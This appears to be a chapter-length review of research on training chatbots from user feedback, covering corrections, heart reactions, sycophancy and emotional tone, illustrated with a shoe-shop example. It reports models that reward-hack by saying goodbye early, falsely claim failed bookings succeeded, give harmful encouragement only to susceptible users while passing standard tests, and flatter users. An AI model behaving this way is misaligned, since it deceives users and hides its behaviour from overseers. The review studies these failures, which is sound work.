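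The known errors came from answers that the researchers had damaged on purpose, for example by swapping a cause and its effect. This let them vary how much the simulated complaint said. The table gives the share of errors fixed:

| What the complaint said | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
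| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A verdict alone helped, but the content of a correction helped considerably more, especially for the weaker model. The researchers didn't vary the emotion in the complaints, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding a remark like "this is hopeless" would have helped further.

The results from real conversations are less secure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out all positive feedback because they were studying repairs, so their results don't address the concern about praise for harmful answers. They also had a model discard complaints that reflected one person's wishes, like the one about the vegan recipe, and keep those relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. Only 47.9% of the complaints passed this filter. A shop would need to use such a filter carefully, because a complaint like "I said size 9" includes a personal detail but also shows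 that the system should use the size a customer has already given, which applies to every customer.

The measure of success also somewhat favours feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether a revision had addressed the complaint, and a model that has read the complaint is more likely to address it. If a user insists that a correct date is wrong, a revision that changes it counts as a success. The damaged answers avoid this problem because their errors are known to be real.

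Hand checks support the same conclusion. The researchers compared the model's decisions with hand-made ones using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.81 for the damaged answers but only 0.24 for the real conversations. Kappa can be low even when most labels match, if nearly all the cases get the same label. Even so, 63 usable examples with a kappa of 0.24 are weak support for the exact percentages.

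The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it was about, but they didn't train any models. Liu and colleagues trained models on such repairs and got mixed results on new requests. Their tests rely on models as judges, so a biased judge may have hidden some of the benefit. But a general bias wouldn't easily explain why training on complaints helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. A shop can therefore be fairly confident that "No, I said size 9" will help a model correct its current answer, but less confident that training on it will improve later answers.

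### Learning every night from users' reactions

The risk in training is greater if a system keeps learning from users without anyone checking. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a small language model that shopped for simulated users on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the model attempted 30 requests, and the user reacted to each result in words. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those at night. Kongsilp then tested it on 50 other requests, with scores from 0 to 100.

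When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14. In another experiment, the model judged itself but could also read the user's reaction. After a year, its average score was 5.

Kongsilp's alternative was a separate model that reads the request and the user's reaction but never sees what the shopping model did. The separate model doesn't change during the experiment, so the shopping model can't influence how it scores reactions. It gives each reaction 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one part was wrong), 0 (wrong) or no score. One of Kongsilp's examples, "I said size 9", gets 20. The shopping model then tries again and changes only what the user asked for.

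Kongsilp built three versions of the reader and trained the first mainly on an existing set of 39,775 reactions with satisfaction labels. It worked fairly well with a simulated user who always used the same plain sentence for the same outcome, or said nothing. But it gave a score of 100 to the reaction of a customer who gave up and warmly thanked the model for trying.

For the second version, a larger model labelled reactions from several datasets and wrote extra examples of sarcasm, vagueness and polite unhappiness. Kongsilp also made the simulated user more realistic. In one case the user wanted size 6.5 men's loafers for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader scored this message 100, and the model trained on its failure that night. Three of the five runs collapsed after training on one to three such thank-yous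 on the first night.

The third version checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and gives a score only if it is. Kongsilp ran the second and third versions on the same recorded reactions. The second wrongly classified 15.8% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 1.0% for the third. The third also recognised fewer real acceptances, 59% compared with 70%.

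| Who chose the lessons | Simulated user | Average score on day 14 | Runs that ended at 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Realistic | 63 | 0 of 5 |
| First reader | Plain | 40 | 0 of 5 |
| Second reader | Realistic | 23 | 3 of 5 |
| Third reader | Realistic | 45 | 1 of 5 |

The third reader's one failed run had learned from a single abandoned attempt on the first night. Early lessons matter so much because there are few of them. Seven of the 20 runs that used a reader learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 0 to 3.

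The collapses are dramatic partly because the task is simple. Before training, the model bought something on only 19% of the test requests. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something on 99%, but its purchases suited the requests no better than before. It had mostly learned to complete a purchase, and the collapsed models had learned not to. A subtler skill might not disappear so quickly.

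All the users were also simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones on WebShop. The instructions for the third reader included a message from a user politely giving up, almost identical to one the second reader had misjudged, so the drop from 15.8% to 1.0% does not come from an independent test. Real customers may be more or less polite than the simulated ones.

Kongsilp then extended the third reader's runs to 60 days. The four that had survived fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 9–22 on day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They were learning from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the true outcome. Having so few lessons could explain the decline, although runs with the first reader had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests investigating it by limiting the judge that knows the outcomes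 to two lessons a day.

### When customers can't see the result

On WebShop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also tried the third reader on τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. One customer asked the model to cancel all upcoming flights. The model didn't do it properly, but the customer replied that everything was perfect. The reader scored this 100, which was an accurate reading of the customer, whose thanks were sincere.

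Overall, 80% of the attempts that the reader accepted were failures. The larger of the two models Kongsilp tested completed 23% of the test tasks before this training and 4% after 30 days of it. Misplaced thanks did not cause all of this fall, since training on true outcomes also lowered the model's score, to 13%. This was apparently because about three-quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks and the model got worse at other things.

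Airline customers' reactions were a particularly bad guide to whether a task had succeeded. Before any training, the reader found approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of successful ones. Kongsilp mentions that the right answer to some of these tasks is to refuse the request, which may explain the difference.

### What to accept and when to abstain

A developer can estimate in advance how many failures a reader will let through. Let s be the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes that the reader accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. Then

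failures among lessons = (1 − s)f / (sa + (1 − s)f).

These invented cases show how the three quantities interact:

| Attempts that succeed | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 3% | 19% |
| 20% | 50% | 15% | 55% |
| 80% | 50% | 15% | 7% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The second and third rows use the same reader. It works tolerably for a system that usually succeeds, but if the system usually fails, more than half of the examples it supplies are failures. This is another reason the first nights are so dangerous. A developer could start with attempts whose outcomes someone has checked, and count users' reactions only once most attempts succeed.

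In the fourth row, customers can't see the result and are equally grateful either way, so the share of failures among the lessons is the same as among all attempts. Kongsilp's figure of 80% is close to this, since the larger model failed about three-quarters of its tasks at the start. The last row shows a much stricter reader in the same situation. It accepts a fifth as many lessons, but the same share of them are failures. Abstaining helps when reactions are unclear, but not when clear reactions are unrelated to the outcome.

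The developer therefore needs to know both whether the customer gave a verdict and whether the customer was in a position to give one. In the shoe shop, that might work like this:

| Message | Clear verdict? | Could the customer tell? | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, I said size 9." | Yes | Yes | Count the answer as wrong |
| "Thanks for trying, I'll look elsewhere." | No | Yes | Abstain, and check whether there was a sale |
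| "Perfect!" after "I've refunded you" | Yes | Not yet | Check the payment first |
| "Perfect!" after choosing a colour | Yes | Yes | Count the answer as good |

The same questions apply to faces. A customer's smile seldom shows clearly what they think of the result, so a careful observer would have to draw no conclusion about the result from most smiles.

Abstaining also gives expressive customers more weight, because a reserved customer who writes "ok" drops out of the data while one who writes "PERFECT!!!" or "USELESS!!!" stays in. Kongsilp suggests also learning from what people do, such as buying, returning, cancelling or asking again. The shop would have these records for reserved and expressive customers alike. If a polite customer gives up, the records show no purchase, and a return can reveal a mistake that the customer couldn't see at the time. But a return may take weeks, and it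 doesn't show whether the chatbot got the size wrong or the customer just didn't like the shoes.

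## Using user approval as a reward

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a message to give it a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the chatbot to attract more hearts and tested them on real users. This uses affect directly as a reward, since a heart records that a user was pleased but not why.

### Users instead of raters

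Han and colleagues at Meta argue that paid raters don't represent users. Raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, so a system trained on their choices learns the researchers' idea of a good answer. The users the chatbot is meant to serve have different goals, circumstances and values.

The complaint is fair, as the InstructGPT example showed. But hearts come from an unrepresentative sample of users and moments. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, mostly in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or want help with personal writing. People who use it for tasks like fixing spreadsheets therefore have almost no influence on the reward. Meta's researchers also still define the target, because they chose hearts over other signals and decided how much weight to give them.

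### Why Meta chose hearts

The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they looked at *retention*, meaning whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They adjusted for how much people had used the chatbot that day. When the share of replies a user gave a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up and 7% lower for the same difference in thumbs-down.

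An 8% rise in the odds is small. If half of all users stayed, it would mean a rise from 50% to about 52%. It is also only a correlation. People who like chatbots probably give more hearts and come back more often, so a chatbot could attract more hearts without making anyone more likely to return. People can also return out of habit or dependence as well as satisfaction.

Even if hearts caused people to stay, training on them would barely affect retention. The most successful version raised the share of messages with a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%, which, at the rate above, would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

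### Predicting hearts

The researchers collected a million replies from real conversations, of which 100,000 had received a heart. This made hearts a hundred times more common in the training data than in actual use, so the reward model had enough of them to learn from. The model took up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message and the reply, and estimated the probability of a heart, which Han and colleagues call P[Love]. A test on later conversations showed that it would score a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time.

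Meta labeled a reply 0 if it received no heart, whether the user disliked it, was satisfied and moved on, or never gave hearts. Its reward model therefore treated a missing heart as a negative example, whereas TAMER learned nothing from a trainer's silence.

Credit assignment was also harder than with raters' comparisons, because the replies came from different conversations. A reward model could learn which conversations attract hearts instead of which replies are good. The researchers tested this on a public dataset of paired answers by discarding one answer from each pair. The resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two answers. However, the labels in that dataset came from people who had compared both answers, so the test didn't cover the ambiguity of a user leaving no heart.

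Users seldom give hearts to refusals, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped. The researchers left the data mostly unchanged and relied on a separate reward for safety.

When Han and colleagues read the replies with hearts, they found encouraging messages, friendly endings and factual answers that users apparently took to be correct. The reward model learned encouragement and friendly endings much better than factual accuracy. It was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

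### Training with three rewards

Training combined three reward models. One predicted how helpful raters would judge a reply to be, another detected unsafe replies, and the third was P[Love]. Each had its own set of prompts. In each round, the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. The weight for love was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate one and 0.3 in an aggressive one. Meta then assigned users to the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

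| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 (−4%) | 1.28 (−16%) |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A million messages received about 1,000 hearts before the training, 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts, and the real uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

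The percentage falls in helpfulness are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged but shrink the 16% fall to about 2%. The formula for raters' choices gives a better idea of the size. If two answers differ by 0.25, as the baseline and aggressive averages do, a rater would choose the better one about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for the moderate version's gap of 0.07.

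The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies were about as long as before. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

They also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. At that point they were often looking back on a chat they had enjoyed, and weren't necessarily pleased by the goodbye itself. Training on this correlation led to goodbyes in conversations that weren't over. When one user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version answered each message with a goodbye.

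Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and saw clear cases only in the aggressive version. But the use of "bye" had already nearly tripled in the moderate version, so a developer who waits for clear cases will notice the problem late.

### A worked example of mixing

Suppose a customer asks the shoe shop's chatbot whether size 9 will arrive before Saturday's race. One reply says honestly that it will arrive on Monday. The other wishes the customer luck, says the shoes are on their way and signs off cheerfully. Suppose the reward models give the honest reply 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for love, and give the farewell 0.6 and 0.9. If both are equally safe, the combined reward is

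reward = 0.7 × helpfulness + w × love,

where w is the weight on love.

| w | Honest answer | Cheerful farewell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The farewell wins once w passes 0.2. In general, the more charming of two replies wins when

w > 0.7 × (helpfulness lost) / (love gained).

Here that is 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.2.

With a constraint, by contrast, high approval can't compensate for low helpfulness. If the shop rejects every reply with a helpfulness score below 0.7, it rejects the farewell, which scores 0.6, whatever weight it gives approval.

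Meta's system used separate prompt sets, so a reply to one of the love prompts competed with its three alternatives on love rather than on a sum of scores. The weight presumably determined how much those prompts influenced the chatbot overall. A farewell could therefore win on such a prompt even if the weight was low. As future work, Han and colleagues suggest counting P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect this constraint to permit a goodbye when the user is leaving and block repeated ones, but they didn't test it.

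### Approval and sycophancy

Well before Meta's experiment, researchers suspected that rewarding approval encourages sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) showed that the preference model, or reward model, behind Anthropic's Claude 2 sometimes scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one. As reinforcement learning went on, the system gave more flattering feedback on work the user liked and repeated more of the user's mistakes.

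The results were mixed, however. When the researchers skipped the training and picked the highest-scoring of many answers, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that reinforcement learning only slightly increased sycophancy in another model, Starling-LM. Starling gave more positive feedback on 70% of poems when the user said they liked them and on 7% when the user said they disliked them, but the model it was built from behaved much the same way. Starling's reward model had learned from data that a language model generated, so this is weak evidence about human approval, but it does suggest that a chatbot can be sycophantic without having learned it from its reward.

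In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, using only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits, and the chatbot learned to give it.

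The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second task reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details about them and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows how training responds to such users, not how common they are. Meta's test on real users, where love reactions were one of three rewards, found nothing as alarming. But averages over a million prompts would be a poor way to detect behaviour aimed at one user in fifty.

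Their results also weaken Meta's case against raters. A chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But it may have a lot of information about a user, and the personal information that makes users' feedback more authentic also makes that feedback easier to exploit.

### The cost of a warm tone

Meta's results would mostly be a matter of taste if a chatbot's tone could change without affecting anything else. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether it can. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts, then trained five models to imitate the rewrites.

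The warm models made more mistakes than the original models. Their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average effect was 7.4 points. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user also wrote that they were feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London.

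Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible. Three of the models were also trained on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these versions did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models' replies were shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. All but the smallest of the warm models performed as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily miss the damage.

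No users rated these models, so approval didn't cause the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, and that models learn the two habits together from human writing. If so, training a model to earn heart reactions could make it less accurate even if no user rewards a falsehood. Meta measured helpfulness and safety in its trained versions, but neither score directly measures factual accuracy. The size of the effect in current products is uncertain because all five models date from 2024 and commercial training is more elaborate.

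### Excessive praise

Flattery can also take the form of praise that contains no false statement about the world. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, separate it from agreement, because a chatbot can contradict someone while calling them brilliant. They measure it as

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted,

and count it as zero if the result is negative. The amount warranted depends on how good the user's contribution is compared with what one would expect from that person. "Great work!" suits a five-year-old who solves a simple sum, but not an engineer.

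By this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies contained excessive praise, compared with 12.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 29.0% for Qwen3 30B and 32.3% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4 reached 53.9%. When a question has no answer key, it is hard to prove that a chatbot is wrong to call a shallow argument profound.

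People disagree about how much praise is too much. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled replies independently agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.58 and with the researchers at an average of 0.45, so the exact percentages depend on whose standard one adopts. The study shows that some recent models still flatter users, mostly in conversations where users have the least to check the flattery against, but it doesn't show where the praise came from.

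### Approval of conversations that weaken judgement

Users may also approve of replies that leave them less able to think for themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They flagged conversations in which Claude's replies could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or make a personal decision for them. Examples include confirming a user's theory that people are persecuting them, declaring a partner toxic, and writing a break-up message that the user sends word for word.

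The share of thumbs-up was above average for all three kinds. When the conversation showed that harm had already happened, users who had acted on Claude's words or moral verdicts gave far fewer thumbs-up than average, and they often said they regretted acting. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more than average, and most showed no sign of regret.

These ratings don't prove that people prefer to be misled, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. Someone who asks for a script and gets one may be pleased just to have it. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. Still, if users had noticed these conversations going wrong and disliked it, the ratings should have been lower.

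Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest did not much change how often the chatbot accepted the invitation. Training on this broader standard seems to have removed the bias towards such answers that comes from rewarding user approval alone, without creating a bias against them.

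### Low weights and constraints

The simplest remedy is to keep approval but give it little weight. In the mixing example, a weight of 0.1 is low enough for the honest answer to win. But the threshold depends on how much less helpful the charming farewell is. If it scored 0.75 for helpfulness instead of 0.6, it would win at any weight above 0.05. A low weight prevents large losses of helpfulness but permits many small ones, which fits the modest changes in Meta's moderate version.

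A low weight also doesn't protect against errors that the other rewards miss. Suppose the farewell falsely promises delivery on Friday, and the helpfulness model doesn't detect the error and gives both replies 0.8. Love then breaks the tie, and the false reply gets the higher total reward even if w is 0.001.

A helpfulness floor has the same problem, since the false promise would pass it. It also doesn't distinguish among the replies above it. With a floor of 0.7 and a love weight of 0.3, a barely adequate reply that scores 0.71 for helpfulness and 0.9 for love gets 0.77, while an excellent one that scores 0.95 and 0.2 gets 0.73. The floor limits how far approval can pull helpfulness down, so the shop would have to set it at the lowest quality it is willing to offer.

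Williams and colleagues also tried using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This generally helped, and it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings. But the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. That also avoided the bad rating, and the filter often failed to remove these conversations. Adding ordinary safety data to the training set helped less. Even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the set, the harmful behaviour remained, but the chatbot did better on safety tests, which would have made the problem harder for a developer to notice.

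A developer can also subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* reports that this reduced flattering feedback more than the unmodified reward did. The penalty applies only to what its detector picks up, so a detector for insincere praise of poems might miss a false delivery date. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, as a good therapist does, but they leave open whether either would work.

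For the shoe shop, the best constraint would be a program that checks the promised delivery date against the courier's records and rejects the reply if they differ, even if the reply would have received many hearts.

### Asking after the outcome

Another remedy is to ask for approval later, when users know the outcome. An immediate rating depends on what the user expects, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. Suppose a customer would give 5 points for shoes that turn out to be waterproof and 1 point for shoes that don't. The chatbot exaggerates, so the customer believes there is a 90% chance that the shoes are waterproof when the true chance is 20%.

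- Expected rating before wearing them: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6
- Expected rating afterwards: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8

Suppose an honest reply puts a customer off buying a product and earns a 3 whether the customer rates it immediately or later. If an exaggerated reply earns more than 3 immediately but less than 3 later, training on immediate ratings favours exaggeration, while training on later ratings favours honesty.

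Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method in *RLHS*. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so a language model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs, and the rating comes afterward. The simulator bases the result on facts about the product, not on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by raising false hopes, even if the simulator is sometimes wrong.

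The ratings used in training came from a language model, but Liang and colleagues tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants had to find a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

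| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The value of a decision is −1 for buying a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. People who used the first chatbot would on average have done better to buy nothing, but their immediate ratings were as high as those from people who used the honest chatbot. A shop that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

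The experiment suits this remedy unusually well because each product either had the feature or didn't, and buyers found out at once. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would be harder to simulate. Waiting also doesn't help if the user never learns the truth. In the Claude data, regret was associated with low ratings, but people who had adopted false beliefs remained satisfied and might give the same thumbs-up if asked again a month later. For these users, the shop or an expert would have to check the facts.

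### Using approval only to evaluate

A developer can also leave approval out of the reward and use it to compare finished versions. Han and colleagues used P[Love] to score ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. None had been trained directly on love. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts when real users tried each version. Meta could therefore predict, before releasing a new version, whether it would please users. Han and colleagues recommend combining P[Love] with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because it mostly measures a positive tone.

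The prediction may be less reliable once a chatbot has trained on the score. P[Love] rose by about 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. Two versions are too few to establish a pattern, and the uncertainty about the 9.7% increase is large, but training would cause this kind of overestimate if it favored replies that the reward model rates more highly than people do.

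Evaluation also creates some selection pressure. A company that builds ten versions and always releases the one with the most predicted hearts is selecting for hearts, much as Meta's training did when it selected the best of four replies. The pressure is far weaker because the company chooses once per release instead of thousands of times during training, but it accumulates if each new version starts from the last one released.

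The shop can avoid most of this by using approval to decide what to investigate instead of using it as a reward. A sharp fall or rise in hearts would be a reason to read the conversations. This is especially true of a rise if sales and returns hadn't improved, since customers might be giving hearts because the chatbot had learned to say goodbye.

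## The tone of corrections given to a language model

When a developer turns a reaction into a numerical reward, a +1 from a delighted customer is the same to the model as a +1 from a bored one. But a model processes the words of a written correction, so a phrase like "this is hopeless" can affect its next answer whether or not the developer has decided what the phrase is evidence of.

Language models learn to write from human text, in which angry messages and calm ones usually get different replies. A rude correction could therefore make a model more careful, but it could also make the model more apologetic or more likely to abandon a correct answer.

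### From a full critique to a single score

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers improve language models with written feedback. Telling a model that it has just divided by the wrong number can help it fix its current attempt but leaves the model itself unchanged. Training the model on such messages affects all its later answers.

Some systems also store feedback in a memory and use it in later tasks. If the shop's chatbot stores raw messages, "this is hopeless" could become part of its input again next week. If it stores only a rule, such as "use the size the customer has already given", it keeps the lesson without the exasperation. It would also keep a wrong rule, and according to the survey, poor memories spread mistakes.

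For training, Tayal and colleagues arrange the methods by how much of the wording they keep. At one end, each training example consists of a request x, a critique v and an improved answer a*. The developer trains the model to raise

p(a* | x, v),

the probability of the improved answer given both the request and the critique. The tone is part of v. If the angry critiques in the data always come with answers that grant whatever the user demanded, the model can learn to give way to anger. Tayal and colleagues don't discuss anger, but they do warn that models trained like this may learn to follow critiques that are wrong.

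The next method uses the verbal critique only to select which of the model's many answers to train it on, so the training signal doesn't include what was wrong with the rest. A third method scores each step of an answer, which records where an error occurred but not why it is an error. This still works much better than scoring only the result, because it makes credit assignment easier. The last method, used in RLHF, records only which of two answers was better.

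Suppose the shop's chatbot looked up the customer's size, searched the stock and wrote a reply. The developer could keep any of the following:

| What the developer keeps | In the shoe example | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole critique | The customer's message and an answer offering size 9 | None of the wording |
| Answers that passed a filter | Answers offering size 9 | The message and the failed answers |
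| A score for each step | Size lookup 0, stock search 1, reply 1 | What was wrong with the lookup |
| A preference | The size 9 answer beats the size 8 answer | Which step failed |

Only the first method exposes the model to the customer's tone. In the others, tone can affect the model only by changing a verdict, for example if an angry message leads the filter to reject an acceptable answer. The shorter records are much easier to collect in bulk, and no theory yet predicts when the full text is useful enough to justify the extra effort.

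### Rude and polite requests

Most research on tone has varied the politeness of a question rather than a correction. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions, each written in five tones. The model answered 80.8% correctly when the prompt was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude, a difference of two questions.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite in tests of GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Neutral or very polite prompts did better than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, and worse in five. The differences were small. In one case, neutral prompts beat very rude ones by 3.11 percentage points, but they also beat very polite ones by 2.15. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed with tone.

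*Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Dobariya and Kumar's, describes an earlier test of ChatGPT 4 with eight prompts ranked from rudest to politest. Accuracy was lowest at level 3 (73.86%) and highest at level 4 (79.09%). If politeness were responsible, neighbouring levels should give similar results. The jump suggests that the exact wording mattered more than its politeness, which would also help explain why the other studies disagree.

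Emotional text may make facts harder for a model to extract. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions about passages written in different emotional tones. The model answered 48% of questions correctly for neutral passages and 31% for angry ones. Training on the same kind of questions raised the scores to 58% and 42%, but left most of the gap. However, the neutral and angry passages were different texts by human writers, so the angry ones may also have been harder in other ways.

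Emotion can also shift a model's judgments. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotions to descriptions of moral situations and had seven models rate how acceptable the behaviour was from 1 to 7. In the paper's main illustration, adding pride and adding fear moved the rating in opposite directions. Smaller models shifted more than larger ones. A developer who uses a small model to decide whether a complaint is justified should therefore check that the model reaches the same decision when the complaint is worded calmly.

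### Correcting a model with sadness

The most direct evidence in favour of emotional corrections comes from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ESC*, who studied models that answer questions about pictures. Their method works like this:

1. The model answers a question about a picture.
2. A second model, the verifier, checks the answer.
3. If the verifier rejects it, the first model gets the picture and the question again, together with an emotional sentence such as "I'm feeling really sad and disappointed right now."
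4. The verifier chooses between the old answer and the new one.

The emotional sentence doesn't describe the error. In one example, the model first answered that a stripe on a car was blue, then correctly answered white after the sad sentence.

The main comparison used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and VLSafe, a set of harmful requests accompanied by pictures. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with, so a lower rate is safer.

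| What the model was given for its second attempt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No second attempt | 71.6% |
| No added sentence | 69.1% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 70.1% |
| "This is very important to my career" | 54.4% |
| A pleasant, low-energy emotion | 49.5% |
| An instruction to find errors and correct them | 49.3% |
| An instruction to review the answer and revise it if needed | 48.6% |
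| An unpleasant, low-energy emotion, such as sadness | 31.2% |

The most important comparison is with the two plain instructions. A sentence expressing sadness worked much better than either, but one expressing a pleasant emotion worked no better than a plain request to check the answer, so it wasn't enough for the sentence to be emotional.

The paper also gives a figure of 50.3% for LLaVA acting as its own verifier. This does not measure correction without emotion, because the experiment changed the verifier rather than removing the emotional sentence. The experiment also seems to have used different settings from the main one, since the usual verifier scored 40.1% in it instead of 31.2%.

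Nguyen and colleagues conclude that emotional feedback triggers self-correction. A simpler explanation is that the model became more reluctant to help a sad person with something harmful. In an earlier experiment, the researchers added emotional sentences to the harmful requests before the model had given any answer to correct, and the attack success rate still fell from 71.6% to 45.2%.

The comparison may also have put the plain instructions at a disadvantage. As the researchers describe the method, the second prompt doesn't include the first answer, and a model can't easily review an answer it hasn't been given. The researchers also used the same test to choose the type of emotion and its position. When they put the sad sentence after the request instead of before it, the rate was 41.7%, much closer to the rate for the plain instructions.

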